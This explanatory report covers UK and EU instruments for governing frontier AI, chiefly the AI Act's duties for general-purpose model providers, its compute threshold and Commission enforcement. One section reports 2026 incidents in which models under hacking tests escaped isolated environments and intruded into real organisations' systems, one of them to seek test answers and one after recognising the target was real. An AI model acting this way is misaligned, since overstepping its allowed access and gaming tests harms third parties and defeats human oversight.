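# Policy instruments for governing frontier AI in the UK and the EU

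## What is frontier AI, and what can European governments reach?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, from writing software to summarising medical records, and other companies can build it into their own products. American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the leading models. The risks that concern governments range from large-scale cyberattacks to systems that people can no longer control. Since 2023, the UK and the EU have both been assembling laws, testing bodies, reporting schemes and conditions on public money to address these risks. How much these instruments can do depends on where a European state comes into contact with a frontier model or its developer, and on what its law allows it to do there.

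### Definitions that move

For the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023, the UK government published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, that defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A companion government paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, added that in October 2023 this mostly meant very large neural networks of the transformer type, the design behind ChatGPT. The definition is relative, so a model that met it in 2023 may well fall outside it in 2026. That is fine for a discussion paper but would be awkward in a statute, because a company needs to know in advance whether a duty applies to it.

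The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, regulates "general-purpose AI models" (GPAI models) and places extra duties on the developers of those with "systemic risk". The Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable damage to such things as public health, public security or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale to products built on the models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so this definition also changes as the frontier advances. The drafters therefore added a numerical threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations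 used to train a model. Companies allocate computing power well before training ends, so they can tell early whether a model will cross the threshold.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares these terms with the "dual-use foundation models" of a 2023 US executive order. The terms are not synonyms, but the institute treats them as attempts to address the same problem, that the most advanced models have uses and abilities their developers cannot readily predict.

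### The model, the product and the organisation that uses it

Suppose an accountancy firm gives its staff a tax assistant, bought from a software company that built it on another company's model. Under the AI Act, the company that trained the model is the provider of a GPAI model, the software company is the provider of an AI system (a "downstream provider"), and the accountancy firm is the deployer. One company can hold two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it offers ChatGPT, which runs on its own models.

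The boundary between model and system is less clear than the example suggests. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model". The AI Act defines an AI system and a GPAI model, but not an AI model as such. Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. By that definition, a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests seems to be part of the system, and someone who downloads only the model does not get it.

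The distinction between a model and the services built on it determines who answers for a failure and whether a remedy works. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT because of how OpenAI had collected personal data to train the underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy applied to the service, while the disputed data may already have been embedded in the model. In the reverse situation, a Chinese court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat over its obscene output. It did not hold the model's developer responsible, because components that the app's developers had added elicited the output.

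AI agents, which act in software or in the world with little human direction, have no separate legal category. The European Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a GPAI model and count as an AI system, and that the two existing definitions therefore cover it.

### Who builds frontier models, and where

In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the research group Epoch AI identifies OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta as the five best-resourced frontier developers. All five belong to American companies, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. China is the only other country with several developers near the frontier. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, the best American model led its Chinese rivals by 2.7% in March 2026.

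Little of this happens in Europe, judging by counts of "notable" models, a wider class than frontier models. According to The Next Web (2026), the AI Index attributes 50 such models in 2025 to American companies and 30 to Chinese ones, twice China's total for the year before. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* gives France and the UK one each, but it gives China 31, so the counts are approximate. Computing power is even more concentrated. Using Epoch AI's database in August 2026, Poleg found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models.

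The physical equipment is just as unevenly spread. Stanford HAI reports that the United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

### The incidents of July 2026

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 gave European politicians a concrete case to argue about. On 16 July Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported a break-in. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent carried out the entire intrusion and reached some internal datasets and several company credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

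Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had powered the agent. The company had been testing the models' hacking ability internally, with their usual tendency to refuse such tasks reduced. The models got out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI said it had never meant to release and had since deactivated.

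Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. By publication, Anthropic had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed. The company considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, since it had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. That seems a fair reading of most of what happened, but one older model recognised that its target was real and carried on. The newest model stopped when it realised the same thing, although Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

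European governments were in an uncomfortable position because the public accounts came from the companies, and the events took place during testing inside American firms, before the question of selling to a European customer arose. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes the Digital SME Alliance, a European association of small technology firms, complaining that Europe's response "has been silence". The Commission's powers to investigate and fine GPAI providers began on 2 August, days after the disclosures.

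### Points of contact

The EU's broadest power over frontier AI developers comes from controlling access to its market. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, so it covers a developer in California that serves European customers. "Placing on the market" means first making the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge.

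The trigger also limits the Act's reach, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. On its face, that exclusion appears to cover a prototype like OpenAI's. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests otherwise, since it calls for providers to report serious incidents caused by a systemic-risk model's development as well as its use. A company that trains a model abroad and never offers it in Europe is even harder to reach.

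European governments can also reach frontier AI through people and physical infrastructure. Users in Europe have rights under data protection and consumer law, and local courts can reach the staff and offices a developer has in London or Paris. Europe has far fewer data centres than the United States, but the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips, and a government can attach conditions to their export. Governments also buy AI products and fund research and public supercomputers.

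Finally, a state can build its own ability to examine models. The UK has gone furthest with its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* describes evaluations of more than 30 models over two years from November 2023.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, weaken several of these means of control. Once such a model is released, governments have no single service to suspend and no complete list of who has a copy. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, a measure that works only on closed models can restrict access to new cyber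 capabilities for about half a year.

### Four kinds of government tool

The instruments that use these points of contact are varied enough to need sorting. Hood (1983), in *Tools of Government*, offered a scheme that students of public policy still use. Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, divided everything a government has at its disposal into four kinds. IPPA's *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017) summarises them: "nodality", a government's position at the centre of information networks; authority, the legal power to command or prohibit; treasure, meaning money and things exchangeable for it; and organisation, its own stock of people, buildings and technology. Hood's further point was that a government uses each kind both to change what others do and to find out what is going on. For frontier AI the scheme gives roughly this:

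| Kind of tool | To change what developers and users do | To find out about models |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Guidance, public warnings, published test results | Model access and incident details that companies volunteer |
| Authority | Legal duties, fines, orders to stop a system, export licences, liability and platform law | Compulsory documentation and incident reports |
| Money | Safety conditions in public contracts, grants of computing time | Disclosure terms in those contracts |
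| Organisation | State teams that repair weaknesses in public systems | Evaluations by the state's own staff |

In *Christopher Hood*, their British Academy memoir, Page and McLean (2025) recall that Hood asked whether collecting tools was any more useful than collecting stamps. He concluded that the scheme probably had little practical use beyond making sense of complexity and perhaps prompting policymakers to think a bit harder.

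One kind of tool often depends on another. AISI's testing is a tool of organisation, but its staff can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access, which at present depends on goodwill. The Commission's power to fine is a tool of authority, but it is of little use without people who understand the models well enough to prove a breach.

### What the law allows each government to do

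The UK Parliament can legislate on any subject. Ministers can publish advice, negotiate with companies and decide what the government buys, but to compel a company to hand over a model or report an incident they need a power that Parliament has given them. That power comes from an Act (primary legislation) or from detailed rules that ministers make under an Act (secondary legislation).

The debate after the July incidents was about this gap. Members of the House of Lords proposed amendments to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which widens cyber security duties for essential and digital services. Mondaq (2026) reports that the amendments would have given the Secretary of State the power to order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres as a last resort. The government rejected the idea, and the Cabinet Office told the BBC that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off", because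 blocking access at home would not stop development or misuse elsewhere.

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, took a more active line in an October speech covered by ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He said that much of the technology on which the country's economy and security will depend comes from abroad, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She was right on the narrow legal question, because a minister's promise to legislate has no legal force until Parliament acts.

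The EU may act only where its treaties give it competence, and no treaty article mentions AI safety. The AI Act rests chiefly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. According to Recital 3, some member states had begun to explore their own AI rules, diverging rules could split the market, and uniform rules would prevent that. Certain provisions on police use of AI, such as those on remote biometric identification, rest on Article 16, which covers data protection. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a July 2026 regulation that amends the Act, also cites Article 114.

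This foundation helps explain why the Act resembles product law, with duties that attach when something enters the market, and why member states may not add their own restrictions on the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them. A French or German government that wanted stricter rules for AI systems would have to use whatever discretion the Act allows or persuade the rest of the EU to change it.

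National security remains the responsibility of the member states under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, so the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Negotiators agreed this exclusion in the last stage of their talks, and it risks adding to legal uncertainty, according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on the kind of harm it might do. The Act therefore still covers a commercial model with dangerous hacking abilities, though not an army's use of that model. Its definition of systemic risk also includes harm to "public security". Intelligence work on such threats belongs to 27 national governments in the EU, whereas one government in the UK is responsible for both the market rules and the security services.

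## What does the EU AI Act require of frontier developers?

Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act contain its rules for frontier developers. Articles 51 and 52 determine which general-purpose AI (GPAI) models count as having systemic risk. Articles 53 and 54 set duties for all GPAI providers, Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models, and Article 56 governs codes of practice. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission gained the power to fine providers for breaching them.

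The 2026 Omnibus changed very little here. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 or later, but did not postpone the obligations of GPAI providers. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows only one change within the six articles, to Article 56(6). The new wording removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission can still write its own common rules under Article 56(9). Elsewhere in the Act, the Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of most AI systems that run on their provider's own GPAI model, so one body now oversees both ChatGPT and its underlying models.

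### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act defines a GPAI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This gives a small company little help in deciding whether the Act applies to it, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That much compute is typical for a model with one billion parameters, which is far smaller than frontier models.

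A model's actual capabilities can override the result of this test. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the test but falls outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model because it does only one job. A broadly capable model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP falls within the definition. The Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on its guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

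### What every provider owes

Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also tell downstream companies, such as the software company behind the tax assistant described earlier, enough about the model's capabilities and limits for them to meet their own duties. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' objections to the use of their work. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

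The summary is the only one of these documents that the public is sure to see. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies in August 2026 because they had not yet published detailed summaries.

Only Article 55 requires developers to assess whether a model is dangerous. Its four duties apply to models with systemic risk. The table shows which duties apply to which models.

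| Duty | Ordinary GPAI model | Open-source GPAI model without systemic risk | GPAI model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
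| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

### The 10^25 threshold

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, because measuring capabilities directly is slow and open to dispute.

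Developers commonly estimate the compute for a standard language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of training tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

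6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This model crosses the threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens, a little more than halfway through its training, but the provider cannot wait until then to report it. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the threshold, and the Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the main training run starts. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. In principle, the AI Office therefore learns about a frontier model months before its release.

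The formula covers only the main training run, but Recital 111 of the Act also includes compute used for fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and for generating artificial training data. A provider whose estimate is just under the threshold therefore has to add this compute to its total.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. The natural evidence is actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model is not among the most advanced. Because the most advanced models keep improving, the model in the example has a much better chance now than it would have had in 2023. The Commission does not accept a model's safeguards as grounds for escaping the classification, since the underlying risk still has to be managed. The extra duties apply while the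 Commission considers the case, so a provider cannot delay them by filing weak arguments.

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. The criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* page, include the number of parameters, the data, the compute, the model's access to tools and its number of business users. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

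### Does the threshold catch the right models?

The 10^25 threshold was already old when the duties became enforceable. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that it dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, still has the same figure.

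Two trends call for opposite changes to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. As computing power gets cheaper, companies well behind the frontier can afford to reach it, so it covers models that pose no unusual danger. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* argues that an efficient model below the threshold could have more dangerous abilities than an inefficient one just above it. Raising the threshold would exempt the models that pose no unusual danger, but it would also exempt more of the efficient ones.

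The threshold also excludes computation that happens while a model is in use. Many current models reason at length before answering, and their results improve as they spend more computation on it. The European Commission partly anticipated this problem in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers. It accepted that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or their "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps.

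The guidelines partly deal with distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability with relatively little compute. The Commission treats everything a provider derives from the same main training run as one model, so a small variant remains covered if the large model it came from met the test (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). But if a rival company trains on a frontier model's outputs, the result is a separate model with its own compute count. That count should include the compute used to generate the outputs, but this is normally much less than the original developer used for training.

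Defenders of the threshold can reply that it only creates a presumption. Training compute is easy to calculate and, unlike a capability test result, can be estimated before a model exists. The Commission can handle exceptions by accepting providers' rebuttals or designating models below the threshold. This is a good answer for models above the threshold that pose little risk, because their providers have a strong incentive to contest the presumption.

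The EU AI Act's notification requirement is much weaker for capable models below the compute thresholds. Under the Act, a model with high-impact capabilities has systemic risk whatever its compute, and its provider immediately takes on the extra duties of Article 55. But until the Commission adopts further criteria, only the compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify. The provider of a capable model below them could therefore have all the Article 55 duties without being obliged to tell the Commission that the model exists. The Commission would have to find and assess the model on its own initiative.

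Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the threshold and add capability benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that prioritised reviewing the compute threshold over the criteria for systemic risk. That order is understandable because a new number is easier to agree on, but the criteria would cover models that pose systemic risk despite falling below the threshold. Any change also takes time, because after the Commission adopts it, the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) normally have three months to object, and either can extend that by three more.

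### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate its model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

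The Code of Practice is meant to fill in the detail of the Act's requirements. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters are for all GPAI providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few with systemic-risk models. That chapter's ten commitments together describe a cycle that each model goes through.

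A company begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will manage systemic risk across its models. The framework says when the company will run evaluations, what results would concern it and how it would respond. Most leading developers had something similar before the Code existed. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares the Code with frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It lists none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

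For each model, the company then identifies the risks, which always include these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights, and develop scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm. In a cyber offence scenario, for example, an unskilled criminal might use the model to break into a hospital network. The company tests the model against the scenario and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

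The next step is to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and the Code leaves the main judgement to the company. The company defines tiers of risk in advance, based mainly on what a model can do. One tier might be "finds known weaknesses when an expert directs it", and a higher one "breaks into a well-defended network unaided". The company also sets out which safeguards would make each tier acceptable, and it must leave a margin for error. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.

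The company then submits a Model Report, which should reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for releasing it. The Code is not a licensing system, because the company does not need the AI Office's approval before release.

The commitments also cover the company's internal organisation. The European Commission's legal analysis *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people who hold these roles need staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team cannot test much without computing time, for example.

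The obvious weakness is that companies set their own standard. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers make judgements when they define "safe", decide which tests are conclusive and choose when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would make companies easier to compare, but a regulator would still need to decide what level of risk tolerance was too high. The drafters had reason to be cautious, because there is no agreed scale for these risks and a standard fixed in 2025 would probably have aged as badly as the compute threshold.

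### Who signed, and what signing does

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and notes that new signatures may take time to appear.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and TechInformed reported that it accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". It must therefore prove by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused altogether. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision in a LinkedIn post in July 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*, and Soares found the company still outside the Code a year later. No leading Chinese developer is on the list. Of the five best-resourced frontier developers, then, four have accepted the safety chapter and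 Meta has not.

Article 55 binds providers whether or not they sign the Code, so it applies to Meta just as it does to OpenAI. Signatories can prove compliance more easily because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for that purpose. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" and have the Commission assess them. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

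The Code gives providers less legal protection than a European harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written by a recognised standards body. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. The Act does not attach that presumption to the Code, and providers can rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard exists. In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office also accepted that signatories might need time after signing to put some measures in place, such as the cybersecurity commitments.

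### Models that never reach the market

Article 55 applies only to providers, who by definition place a model on the market, and the Act excludes research and development before that point. On this wording, a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only in its own laboratory seems to have no obligations.

Other passages support the opposite reading. Providers must assess risks that stem from a model's development, and the Commission considers that a model's life begins when its main training run starts. Under Recital 97, purely internal uses are exempt if they are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals help courts interpret an article, but they cannot create a duty that the article does not contain. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*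 (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has defended the Act on the ground that it covers the whole life of a model.

The duties most plausibly cover a model during internal use before it goes on the market, but not a model that its developer keeps to itself. No court has ruled on this. For OpenAI's prototype from the July incident, the answer depends on facts about its training that outsiders lack. If it came from the same main training run as a model on sale in Europe, the guidelines would treat the two as one model, and OpenAI would have had to assess and mitigate the prototype's risks. If it came from a separate run, OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply to it.

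Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* discusses Anthropic's decision to release its Claude Mythos model only to vetted partners because of the model's hacking abilities. A limited release like this would probably count as placing the model on the market if even one partner were European, because the Act's definition sets no minimum number of customers.

### Open, older and modified models

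Open-weight developers are exempt from some documentation duties, provided that their models have no systemic risk. To qualify, they must publish the parameters and information on the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that they also may not charge for it. The exemption does not apply to models above the compute threshold for systemic risk. Digital Magazin cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly four times the threshold. Meta's duties for such a model are formally the same as OpenAI's for a closed one, but they are much harder to carry out after release because Meta cannot update or monitor copies on other people's computers. It therefore has to rely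 mostly on the assessment before release.

Models that went on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Omnibus did not change that date. Under the Commission's guidelines, a version that a provider fine-tunes in 2026 from a model it first sold in early 2025 still counts as the same model, so it would seem to keep the later deadline. The later deadline matters less for frontier risk each month, as developers replace their old models with newly trained ones.

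Under the guidelines, as summarised in Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification. For the 200-billion-parameter model above, a third is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, far beyond most companies' budgets. Thousands of businesses that make small adjustments to a model for their own purposes therefore avoid a provider's duties.

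People who make an open-weight model more dangerous by training it to stop refusing harmful requests will also almost never become providers under this test, because that training takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. The original developer remains responsible and has to consider before release how easily others could remove the safeguards. As Mondaq notes, the Act treats that possibility as a factor that can increase a model's systemic risk.

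## How does the European Commission enforce the AI Act?

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on GPAI models, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office. A national regulator that is concerned about a frontier model therefore has to ask the Commission to act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, examine a model, require changes to it, take it off the EU market and fine its provider. By early December, it was known to have used only the power to demand information.

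### From a complaint to a ban

Suppose a Californian developer with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion sells a systemic-risk model in the EU. The developer states in its Model Report to the AI Office that the model cannot break into a well-defended network unaided. A Dutch software company building a security product on the model discovers that it can.

Article 89 gives downstream providers like the Dutch company a right to complain, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how. A worried employee of the developer could use the whistleblower tool mentioned in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The scientific panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. None of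 these obliges the AI Office to use its powers.

The AI Office would probably begin by talking to the developer. On its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's first tool of choice. Staff would ask the developer how it tested the model and why it missed the ability. The developer could decline to answer without risking a fine, but refusing would make a formal request more likely. If the developer repeats the test, admits the mistake and adds a safeguard, the matter may end there and may never become public.

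If the answers are vague, the Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong or incomplete reply. The developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. Sources disagree about the maximum fine for ignoring or misleading the Commission at this stage. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Mondaq gives 3% or €15 million, which matches Article 101 and is the same as the maximum for breaching the Act's main duties. The lower figures come from Article 99, which deals with AI systems.

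If the documents do not settle whether the model can do what the Dutch company found, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board of member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. The Commission must specify in a decision what access it wants and by when. It can ask for the model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators did, which the developer could otherwise use to study the tests and train the model to pass them.

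The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this work. When judging their independence, it must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to keep them.

If the evaluation confirms the danger, the Commission can use Article 93 to require safeguards or, in the most serious cases, to have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. Article 94 gives the developer the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which include a statement of reasons and normally at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. The developer can also offer commitments, such as blocking hacking requests from customers it has not vetted. If the Commission accepts them, it can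 make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle this way.

Enforcement could take many months, so the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it has made a prima facie (provisional) finding that the provider has broken the Act.

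The Commission's power to order interim measures against a model is open to legal challenge, because Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act do not expressly grant it. The Commission adopted the regulation providing for these measures under Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that rules of procedure cannot create a new power to keep a model off the market. The Commission's best answer is probably that Article 93 already allows restrictions, and that an interim measure only imposes one earlier. The courts will not have a case to decide until the Commission uses the power.

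### The fine and the appeal

Before fining a developer, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the full file, and they may not share it with the developer. To impose a fine, the Commission must establish that the breach was intentional or negligent.

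Under Article 101 the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

- For the developer with a turnover of €50 billion, 3% is €1.5 billion, so the maximum is €1.5 billion.
- For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and it must be proportionate. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. He also points out that other EU laws set higher ceilings, with 6% under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, and 4% under the data protection law.

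The maximum fine for a large developer is three per cent of annual turnover, or about eleven days' sales, which it could survive. Losing access to the EU market would probably worry it more. If a fifth of its sales came from the EU, losing those sales for about eight weeks would cost it as much as the maximum fine.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it ends. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court.

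The developer can challenge a decision before the EU's General Court within two months, then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Going to court does not automatically suspend the decision, so a developer that wants to keep selling a restricted model during the case has to persuade a judge to grant an interim order.

### What national authorities do

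National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission supervises all GPAI models. The 2026 Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), assigns some AI systems to the AI Office. These include systems, such as ChatGPT, that run on a model from the same company or corporate group, and systems built into the very large platforms and search engines that the DSA covers. National authorities keep responsibility for certain sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts.

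The AI Office's powers over these systems differ from its powers over models:

| | GPAI models | AI systems under the AI Office | Other AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The model behind ChatGPT | ChatGPT | A tax assistant built on another company's model |
| Supervisor | Commission, through the AI Office | AI Office | National authorities |
| Power to enter business premises in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
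| Daily penalties for continued refusal | No | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Depends on national law |
| Maximum fine for misleading information | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million | 1% or €7.5 million |

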